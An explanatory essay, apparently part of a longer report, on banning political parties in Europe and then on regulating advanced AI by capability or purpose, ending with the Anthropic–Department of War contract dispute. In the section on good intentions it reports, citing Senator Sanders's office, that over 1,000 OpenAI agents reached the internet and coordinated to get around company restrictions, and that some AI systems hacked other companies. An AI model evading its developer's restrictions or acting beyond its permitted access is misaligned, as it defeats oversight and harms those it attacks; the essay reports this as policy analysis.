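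In *United Communist Party of Turkey v. Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered a party that Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved before it could begin its activities. The Turkish judges dissolved the party because its name contained the word "communist", which the law on parties prohibited, and because its programme referred to a Kurdish nation, which they took as separatism. They did so even though they found that the party accepted pluralism and universal suffrage. The Turkish government argued that a state need not wait for an imminent risk of violence when its territorial integrity is at stake.

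The Strasbourg judges ruled unanimously against Turkey. They held that a name alone could not justify dissolution, and noted that the party's programme called for a peaceful and democratic solution to the Kurdish question. They accepted that a programme may hide a party's real intentions, and said that this should be checked by comparing the programme with what the party does, but this party had not had time to do anything.

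*Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003) concerned a much more powerful organisation. Refah, the Welfare Party, was an Islamist party that won about 22% of the vote in 1995 and led a coalition government under Necmettin Erbakan from June 1996. The Turkish Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998 and barred Erbakan and other leaders from certain political activities for five years. A panel of the Strasbourg court upheld this by four votes to three, and the court's seventeen-judge Grand Chamber then upheld it unanimously.

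In that judgment, the European Court of Human Rights said judges must ask whether there is plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy, whether the leaders' and members' acts and speeches are attributable to the party as a whole, and whether those acts and speeches together show clearly that the party wants an undemocratic society. The court added that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its policy.

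The judges thought Refah had a real chance of governing alone. It had taken about 35% in local elections in 1996, and a poll in January 1997 suggested that it would win 38% in an immediate general election and might win 67% four years later. Refah's lawyers replied that it had governed for a year without proposing any law to introduce sharia. The judges answered that it had been sharing power with a centre-right party and could not be expected to show its full programme in a coalition. This argument is partly fair, since coalition partners do restrain each other. But it could be used to dismiss almost any evidence of good behaviour in government, which makes it hard for a party to prove that it has changed.

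The third ruling, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), arose from ETA's decades of killing in pursuit of Basque independence. The Spanish Supreme Court dissolved the two parties in 2003, and the European Court upheld the ban. According to Law and Pluralism's case summary, *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain*, the Spanish court's ground was a strategy of "tactical separation", under which ETA kept its political and armed wings formally apart.

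Spain does not regard this as militant democracy. According to Baraník, its Constitutional Court has ruled that parties may pursue any aim if they use democratic means. Basque independence was therefore a lawful aim, and other parties went on campaigning for it. A defender of the conduct view might well accept the Spanish ban, because helping an armed group is conduct.

Lawyers disagree about whether the German potentiality test is strict enough for the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Hogan considers it a lower threshold than the imminent risk that the Strasbourg court required in *Refah*. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said in 2017 that its test was no less strict, because Strasbourg had upheld the bans on Basque parties without asking how large the parties were or how much they threatened the constitution. That is true, but those parties had links to people committing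 murder. The German test would allow the state to ban a peaceful party whose victory was possible but still years away, and the Strasbourg court has not clearly approved such a ban.

### Proving what a party wants

Courts do not simply take a party's word for its aims. Few parties now openly state aims that could get them banned, because they have learned from the law which phrases to avoid. Baraník notes that even the most radical parties in Europe no longer say they want to overthrow parliamentary democracy, and instead concentrate on attacking particular targets such as equality for migrants.

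The German judges therefore look for a party's real aims, not its professed ones. They start with the programme, then read speeches by its leaders, training and propaganda material, party newspapers, and any writers whom the party treats as authorities on its ideology. They can also infer its aims from praise for the Nazi Party. In the NPD's case, the published programme was enough to show that the party's aims were unconstitutional, and its chairman confirmed in court that the programme matched the party's convictions.

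Refah's constitution and coalition agreement contained nothing objectionable, so the case against it rested on the conduct of seven politicians. Erbakan had proposed in 1993 that people should live under different legal systems according to their religion. One member of parliament had promised to "fight to the end to introduce sharia", and several others had hinted at using force. The judges attributed Erbakan's statements to the party because he was its chairman and had never said he was speaking only for himself. They attributed the others' remarks to Refah because it had put the speakers forward for important posts, disciplined nobody until the dissolution case had begun, and sent one of the speeches to its branches as training material. They gave no weight to the later expulsions because they thought Refah had made them only to escape the ban.

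Evidence of an organisation's aims can include silence. The Spanish courts relied heavily on Batasuna's refusal to condemn ETA's attacks, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed that a politician's silence can be as telling as open support when everyone else condemns a murder.

The German rules limit guilt by association. The acts of leading officials count against a party automatically, but an ordinary member's remark counts only if it was made in a political context and the party approved or condoned it. A crime by non-members counts only if the party helped, had personal links with the group responsible, or had members who took part. These rules matter because almost any large party has members who say appalling things.

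### What bans have achieved

Bans have mostly fallen on small parties, which makes their effects hard to measure. The Socialist Reich Party was banned in 1952, and no openly neo-Nazi party has held power in Germany since, but voters also had other reasons to abandon the far right, including West Germany's growing wealth. By the late 1960s the NPD, which drew on many of the same circles, had 61 seats in state parliaments and came close to entering the Bundestag.

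The ban on the KPD did more harm. Prosecutors opened more than 100,000 investigations into suspected communists during the 1950s and 1960s, and courts convicted several thousand people, some of them for little more than keeping up old party contacts. In 1968 communists founded a new party with nearly the same name, the DKP, and the government did not try to ban it. The DKP never won a seat in the Bundestag, which suggests that the ban was not needed to keep communists out of parliament.

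Turkey's ban on Refah did not keep its politicians out of power. They moved to the Virtue Party, which the Constitutional Court dissolved in 2001, and then divided into two new parties. One was the Justice and Development Party (AKP) of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul. It won 363 of 550 seats in November 2002, three months before the Strasbourg judges confirmed that Turkey had been entitled to dissolve Refah. Erdoğan has been in power since 2003. In 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to close the AKP as well, one short of the majority required.

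People draw opposite lessons from the ban on Refah. The AKP began by dropping Refah's religious programme and seeking membership of the European Union, so the ban may have moderated the movement, at least for some years. But Erdoğan later concentrated power in the presidency, and his government's prosecutors have jailed leading opponents, so others think the judges were right to be afraid. Either way, the case gives little support to the idea that a court can keep a popular movement out of office.

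Spain's ban on Batasuna has the best claim to success. Batasuna's supporters tried to continue through other parties, and the courts pursued those too. Law and Pluralism's *Eusko Abertzale Ekintza* describes a 2013 ruling in which the Strasbourg judges upheld the dissolution of one that had collaborated with Batasuna politically and financially. In 2011 former Batasuna leaders founded Sortu, a party whose statutes explicitly rejected violence, including ETA's, and the Constitutional Court allowed it to register the following year. ETA gave up its armed campaign in October 2011 and dissolved in 2018. In the 2024 Basque election, the left-wing coalition to which Sortu belongs won as many seats as the governing party. The ban had given Basque separatists a strong reason to break with ETA, although police had also arrested much of ETA's leadership by the time it gave up its campaign. The ban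 worked by making the separatists pursue the same aim by different methods.

### Abuse and error

Critics worry first about who will use the power. A government can apply for a ban on its rivals, and the majority in parliament often helps choose the judges. In Thailand, the Move Forward Party won the most seats in the 2023 election after promising to relax the law against insulting the monarchy. The Constitutional Court treated this promise as an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order and dissolved the party in August 2024. Nearly all its remaining members of parliament joined a new party within days. The Thai judges, too, restricted an organisation for its declared aims to defend a constitution.

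Supporters reply that the procedure should be designed carefully. Hogan argues that a test of potentiality is acceptable in Germany because Article 21 protects only a narrow core of principles and the judges are well insulated from political pressure. In states with broader grounds for a ban or weaker courts, Hogan prefers the stricter test of imminent danger, since a vague possibility of future harm leaves more room for abuse. This is sensible, but it raises a general difficulty for militant democracy, because the countries where democracy is most at risk, and where such a power is most needed, often have the courts that are hardest to trust with it.

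Judges can also be wrong in good faith. The forecast that Refah might win 67% came from a single poll about an election four years away, and the judges acknowledged that polls are uncertain. Once a court has dissolved a party, nobody can find out whether it would have done what the court feared. But a decision not to ban is also a prediction, and if it is wrong there may be no free court left to correct it. Van den Bergh's argument about correction therefore supports a ban, but it is also a reason to make the ban easy to undo, for instance by letting the members stand for other parties. In the Refah case 152 of the party's members of parliament kept their seats, and the Strasbourg judges counted this towards finding the ban proportionate.

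The Weimar Republic is a less certain precedent for militant democracy than Loewenstein's followers tend to assume. German states banned the Nazi Party in the early 1920s, and it re-formed in 1925. In April 1932 the national government banned the party's paramilitary wing, the SA, but a new chancellor lifted the ban two months later, hoping to win Hitler's support. The republic had some legal means to act against the Nazis, but the people in charge lacked the will to keep using them. Militant democracy does not solve that problem, because someone must still be willing to ask for a ban.

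### Too small or too big

The timing of bans is now a practical question in Germany because of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that has been the second largest in the Bundestag since 2025. In January 2025 the Bundestag debated for the first time whether to seek a ban on it. The left-wing newspaper nd reported that about 120 members from several parties had backed a motion from the previous November, but that there was too little time to pass it before the election. During the debate the Green politician Renate Künast complained that the NPD was too small to ban and the AfD was too big, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Történelmi vita a Bundestagban az AfD betiltásáról* (2025). The Christian Democrat Philipp Amthor warned that proceedings would only strengthen the AfD's role as a martyr.

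Künast's complaint is unfair as a description of the law, which sets no upper limit on a party's size, but it describes the politics well. While a party is weak, a ban seems unnecessary and is unlawful under the 2017 test. Once the party is strong, a ban would deprive millions of voters of their representatives, and they might not accept it. The potentiality requirement shortens the period in which a government can act and gives it a reason to delay.

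The AfD's position is almost the reverse of the NPD's. Nobody seriously doubts its potential to achieve its aims. Infokava's *AfD could lead a German state for the first time* reports that the party won 43.8% of the vote and 39 of 83 seats in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026. The state parliament is due to vote on 8 December on making the party's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, premier. The dispute is about what the AfD's aims are. The party says its programme is beyond reproach, so its opponents have to prove its real aims from speeches and from how it treats its own radicals.

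A 2026 report by the Society for Civil Rights, a campaigning legal organisation, rates the chances of a ban on the AfD as good. News.at's *Gutachten* summarises its evidence. The report describes the party's policy as aimed at excluding and legally devaluing foreigners, Muslims and Germans with a migrant background. It also finds that no faction in the AfD still publicly and persistently opposes the radicals, and that the party expels many members but not those who stand out for anti-constitutional positions. The finding on expulsions resembles the reasoning about discipline in *Refah*.

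In February the administrative court in Cologne ruled on whether the domestic intelligence agency could classify the whole AfD as extremist. The court was sufficiently certain that some people in the party were working against the democratic order, but did not find that they shaped its overall character. The ruling is provisional and concerned surveillance, not a ban, but it suggests that the Constitutional Court might find the AfD's aims harder to establish than the NPD's. One possible response is to target only part of the party. Deutschlandfunk's *Pistorius und Özdemir plädieren für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reports that Boris Pistorius, a Social Democrat, and the Green politician Cem Özdemir proposed in August that a ban application should concentrate on four eastern branches.

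The politicians who would have to apply for a ban on the AfD remain divided. Georg Maier, the interior minister of Thuringia, calls an application a constitutional duty, though he is not certain it would succeed. His counterpart in Saxony thinks people underestimate how high the legal hurdle is (Deutschlandfunk's *"Verpflichtung aus der Verfassung": Thüringens Innenminister Maier wirbt für Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) quotes both). The federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, wants a systematic review of the question. Josef Schuster, who leads the Central Council of Jews and long opposed a ban, now says he has to reconsider. Thorsten Frei, who leads the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, told a newspaper that a ruling in the AfD's favour would give the party a seal of approval, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesjustizministerin Hubig (SPD) dringt auf Klarheit über AfD-Verbotsverfahren*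 (2026).

The AfD's co-leader, Alice Weidel, expects an application to ban the party in 2027. The second NPD case took just over three years and the KPD case nearly five, so the judges might not decide before the federal election due in 2029.

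## The view that rules should follow capability, whatever the developer says

People who hold the third view want governments to base AI rules on what a system can do and apply them to everyone who builds one, whatever the developer's aims. Safety regulators mostly don't consider aims. An aviation authority does not ask whether an aircraft maker means well, since a badly designed wing fails either way. By contrast, German judges in the second NPD case had to decide both what a small party wanted and whether it could get it, which took them more than three years.

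### Good intentions and dangerous systems

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. None of the operators wanted an explosion, and knowing their aims would not have helped an inspector find the flaws in the reactor's design. AI developers have had accidents too, though far smaller ones. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their systems hacked into other companies.

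The argument may be stronger for AI than for reactors, because a developer cannot simply pass its own aims on to a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) explains that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They run a training process that adjusts up to trillions of weights, and nobody can afterwards set a goal in those weights by hand. A well-meaning developer could therefore end up with a hostile system. The developer could also lose control of a harmless one, since a thief who copies the weights gets the system's abilities without the developer's good intentions.

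A developer's intentions still affect its behaviour, since a company that fears its own product will probably test it for longer and guard it better. But a regulator can require testing and security directly, and can check them without judging whether the developer is sincere.

Aims are also easy to disguise. Europe's radical parties have learned which phrases to avoid, and companies would probably learn faster. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have openly said they are building superintelligence, while Anthropic prefers euphemisms like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A rule that depended on the word "superintelligence" would cover the first three companies but not Anthropic, although all four are building similar things. It might also cover the US government, since President Trump announced in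 September 2026 that official documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Capability, by contrast, leaves evidence that outsiders can examine. Evaluators can test whether a model completes a task, and inspectors can count the chips in a building. Passing a test proves that the model can do the task, but a capable model may fail because the evaluators prompted it badly. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule meant to stop someone from building it has to rely on something other than test results.

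### The Sanders–Casar definitions

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence while drafting the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The summary they published with their announcement on 3 September used a "match or exceed" threshold. The bill they introduced on 23 September required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under that definition, a company that planned only to match human experts would no longer be planning a superintelligence.

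The other provisions of the Sanders-Casar bill would still apply. One is an immediate pause on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by size. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the threshold as at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell such systems, and they would have to submit plans before starting development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

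The bill's widest provision would ban AI systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. Del Schlangen quotes it in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence counts as a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the bill names six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one such trait, including inside their own company. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

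Schlangen objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' present models. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Schlangen's reading of the text is fair, but the sponsors might not mind that outcome much. Casar said that the bill would immediately halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". In November Casar told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress.

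The bill's drafting causes more problems in borderline cases. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once, without a definition. Almost any language model can produce a convincing falsehood, so on a literal reading a student who keeps a published model on a laptop may possess a system that can deceive humans. A court would probably read the bill more narrowly. Measurement does not settle such questions either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of the use of AI in research. A judge would still have to decide whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

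The British bill that Alex Sobel introduced, which ControlAI wrote, has a similar structure. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a ban on developing superintelligence, together with powers to monitor and restrict its precursors. It is a private members' bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### A ceiling on computing power

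In November 2025, Scher and three other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

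The thresholds fit together reasonably well. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ of the low-precision operations used in training each second, and half of that is a realistic average. At that rate, sixteen of them would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A group small enough to escape the chip rule could train a modest model without approval, but would take much longer to cross the prohibited line.

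This ceiling is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft agreement would forbid anyone to train another model with that much computation. Neither model would count as advanced under the American bill, although either might still have one of the six precursor characteristics.

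Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing power it takes to produce a dangerous system. They chose a low ceiling because setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with the same computing power more capable each year. Leahy and Alfour give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which may have cost about $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs about $73. Computing power therefore becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time, and a regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling.

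For this reason the draft agreement would also restrict research. It would prohibit work on algorithms that advances AI towards superintelligence, as well as work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Judging where a piece of research is heading is much harder than counting chips. A cheaper method of training models might help a hospital, a chatbot company and a superintelligence project equally. Mark and Scher, in their analysis of US constitutional law, regarded restrictions on publishing research as the riskiest in court, so an American judge would be most likely to strike down the part of the agreement that deals with better algorithms.

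The agreement also depends on wide participation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### Defining a ban by its outcome

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernández criticised this approach in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post about proposals to ban artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas. She argued that a ban defined by an outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

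A law against AI systems that are likely to cause harm could apply before anyone is hurt, as courts already do with similar laws in other areas. But a judge would have to predict the harm, and experts disagree about whether superintelligence would cause it. A company's lawyers would find scientists to testify that its system was safe, and prosecutors would find others to testify that it was not.

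Hernández also worried about vagueness. Courts can tolerate a fuzzy line between murder and manslaughter because a mistake is tragic for a few people but society survives it. Companies exploit fuzzy lines, as multinationals do when they arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law, and a ban on extinction-level AI would be useless if companies avoided it 80% of the time. Hernández proposed banning precursors, such as a demonstrated ability to replicate without human help or to acquire resources, and imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Hernández expected that, without lawyers' help, politicians would settle for limits on computing power because it is the easiest thing to measure.

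A year later, Sanders and Casar's bill did ban precursors, and Schlangen's complaints show the drawback. A precursor is by definition not yet dangerous in the way people fear, so banning it also stops useful systems. The two critics also want opposite changes to the penalties. Schlangen objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, while Hernández would not require even recklessness for a penalty.

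Hernández's model is nuclear arms control, with its precise figures such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. But international inspectors use those figures to plan their checks, and a state with less plutonium may still be breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told senators that facts indicating that "the purpose of a particular activity" was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation by a country that had not yet built one. Nuclear law therefore takes account of the purpose of the material as well as the amount.

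### How aims come back

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a ban on *developing* it differs from a ban on possessing an object. US law restricts machine guns by what they can do. A rifle counts as one if it fires automatically or if someone could readily restore it to do so, whatever the owner wants it for. But the Supreme Court held in *Staples v. United States* (1994) that prosecutors must prove the owner knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun.

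A superintelligence can't be examined until a developer has built one. Somebody who wants to enforce the ban earlier can look at the size of a training run, look for warning signs in existing models, or ask what the developer is trying to build. Two companies might run identical data centres, one training a model to predict the weather and the other training a general agent. The quickest way to tell them apart would be to look at the plans and instructions of the people in charge.

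Penalties for attempts raise the same question more sharply. According to Orlando Advocate's copy of the press release, the bill's prison terms and other penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. If courts read "attempts" in the ordinary sense, which requires intention, a chief executive's announced plan to build superintelligence would be strong evidence of intent, and a more discreet rival with the same chips would be harder to convict. The rival could still be guilty of recklessly developing a system with a precursor characteristic.

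Showing that its methods could never have worked would not necessarily help the first company. Courts generally convict a pickpocket of attempted theft even if the pocket was empty. Applied literally, that rule might also make a criminal of a hobbyist who announces a superintelligence project and buys one graphics card. The Model Penal Code lets a judge dismiss a charge if the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that it endangered nobody. This would protect hobbyists roughly as Germany's potentiality requirement protects small parties from being banned.

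"Circumvent" also refers to a purpose. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report, but lawful to split it for another reason. A developer that trained a model in several stages, each below the threshold, might have sound engineering reasons or might be evading the law, and the logs could look much the same.

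Declared aims also influence which restrictions people think would work. Sanders's earlier bill would stop the construction of large data centres. Leahy and Alfour oppose such a ban if it applied only in the United States, partly because the companies have said that superintelligence is their goal. They expect such companies to spend the construction money on better algorithms or to build abroad. A company that only wanted to sell chatbots might raise its prices instead. If Leahy and Alfour are right, a regulator who ignored aims could choose a measure that the most determined developers would get around.

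The ban's sponsors also appeal to what the companies have said. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the bill as holding the developers "to their words", citing statements in which Meta and OpenAI pledged to stop development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. As in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the companies' statements are only an argument for a rule that would bind everyone.

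### Laws that already depend on purpose

US law defines drugs partly by intended use, so a product is a drug if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. The definition of a medical device is similar. In 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned General Mills that it was selling Cheerios as an unapproved drug, because of a claim on the box that the cereal would lower cholesterol by 4% in six weeks. Without that claim, the same cereal would not have counted as a drug.

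The FDA need not accept a maker's account of what a product is for. It can infer what it calls objective intent from the product's advertising, design and distribution. In 1996 the agency claimed authority over cigarettes, although the packets carried no medical claims, partly because manufacturers' internal documents showed that the companies designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2000, but on the ground that Congress had dealt with tobacco separately.

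Judges do not usually think that regulating a product according to its seller's claims punishes speech. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), a federal appeals court let the FDA treat a saw palmetto extract as a drug because its sellers wanted to claim that it relieved symptoms of an enlarged prostate. The court relied on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, a hate-crime case in which the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's words as evidence. The seller's claim is likewise evidence of whether the product is being sold as a drug. The law regulates that sale, so people who are not selling saw palmetto may still praise it.

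This reasoning has limits. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), another appeal court overturned the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had recommended an approved drug to a doctor for unapproved uses. Doctors may lawfully prescribe it for those uses, and the judges thought the government had in effect prosecuted Caronia for what he said. A restriction seems more vulnerable when the offence consists only of speech about a legal transaction.

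The EU's AI Act also sorts many systems by "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. Software for sorting job applications faces strict requirements because of what its provider says it is for. If a customer puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use, the customer takes on the provider's duties.

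Article 5 of the Act, which lists banned practices, handles aims differently. It prohibits certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A provider whose technique has that effect therefore cannot escape the ban by showing that it didn't intend to manipulate anyone. A bad objective is not enough on its own, because the technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Hernández describes the Article 5 bans as applying only after harm has become measurable, which overlooks the words "reasonably likely".

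Purpose matters most in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Many poisons have peaceful uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks, can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A list of banned substances would either cripple industry or leave out most of the dangerous chemicals, and a state could get round it by inventing a new poison. The convention therefore treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine in a water plant is legal, but the cylinders of it that the Syrian air force dropped on Douma in 2018 were chemical weapons.

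The reference to quantities guards against false declarations. A factory may declare that its thiodiglycol is for ink, but inspectors can ask how much ink it sells. The declared aim decides which rules apply only if the physical facts support it.

### Purpose and general-purpose AI

These laws work best for AI that a company sells for one job. In the United States, a chatbot advertised as a treatment for depression can be a medical device, and the FDA could regulate it under existing law. A general model, by contrast, can write code, draft a contract or discuss a patient's symptoms, and its provider can keep it out of many strict categories if the instructions exclude the uses those categories cover.

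European legislators ran into this difficulty while negotiating the AI Act, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models based on capability. Providers of models with "high-impact capabilities" have extra duties of testing, security and incident reporting. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider may try to rebut the presumption.

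Unlike a claim that a cereal lowers cholesterol, which describes a use, a company's statement that it is building superintelligence describes a level of ability. The uses that companies mention alongside it are nearly always benign. If a law judged superintelligence only by its intended use, every developer would name medicine and science, probably sincerely, and would pass. People who fear losing control of such a system do not think its builder's peaceful purpose would make it any safer.

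The general purpose criterion could still be useful for precursors. Leahy and Alfour want to ban superintelligence but only monitor and regulate its precursors, because chips and present models also serve medicine, industry and defence. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A treaty modelled on the one for chemical weapons could allow large training runs for declared purposes of that kind and let inspectors check that the data, tests and number of chips fit the purpose. It would need a capability limit for systems that no purpose could justify.

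### The export restrictions of June 2026

The US government has already restricted models because of what they could do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to halt access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said the reason was their hacking ability, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). He called the restriction temporary and the use of an export law awkward.

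Export law is an awkward fit because Congress wrote it to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals, whereas Lieu was describing a decision about whether the public could have a model at all. But it does suit an emergency. It covers software and technical information, it can apply when a foreigner receives controlled technology inside the United States, and the department can require a licence by writing to a single company without first publishing a rule.

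In July Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut down those systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

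A published threshold has an advantage over restricting one company at short notice, because outsiders can check whether officials apply it to everyone. Hacking ability would be a reason to restrict any company with an equally capable model. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Department of War over what it would let the armed forces do with its models, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether officials acted because of the model's hacking ability or because of the dispute.

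## How US courts divided over Anthropic's stated limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began over a contract. The company had said it would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for two purposes. In early 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco found that officials had punished the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington found that officials had lawfully excluded Anthropic for refusing a term they considered essential.

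### From contract to ultimatum

Most of the facts are undisputed, and the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets them out in the most detail. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

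Anthropic's terms of use for the Department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision. Anthropic allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It could not see what the Department did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two limits.

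In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Department platform, GenAI.mil. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a weapon by itself. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

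By January both sides were arguing in public. On 9 January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies. Meanwhile, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation. Anthropic later gave the court media reports that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials had begun to doubt whether they could rely on the company.

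Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced he was directing the Department to designate the company. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

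On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received a letter about the designation that day and sued on 9 March. It did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, according to its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026).

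### Two laws and a few different words

Hegseth used two laws that allow officials to exclude a supplier from sensitive government work. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that suppliers of parts and software might let counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. The older law covers the military's national security systems. Federal agencies generally can use the newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

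Under the 2010 law, the danger has to come from "an adversary" who might sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it, disrupt it or "otherwise degrade" it. The 2018 law refers to "any person", adds extracting data to the list of forbidden acts, and replaces both "subvert" and "degrade" with "manipulate". People can manipulate something without the bad faith that "subvert" implies, either for good reasons or just by handling it.

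Under both laws the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The 2010 law also requires him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why he rejected them. The 2018 law requires him to notify the supplier and let it reply before he decides, but he may postpone both steps if national security is urgently at stake.

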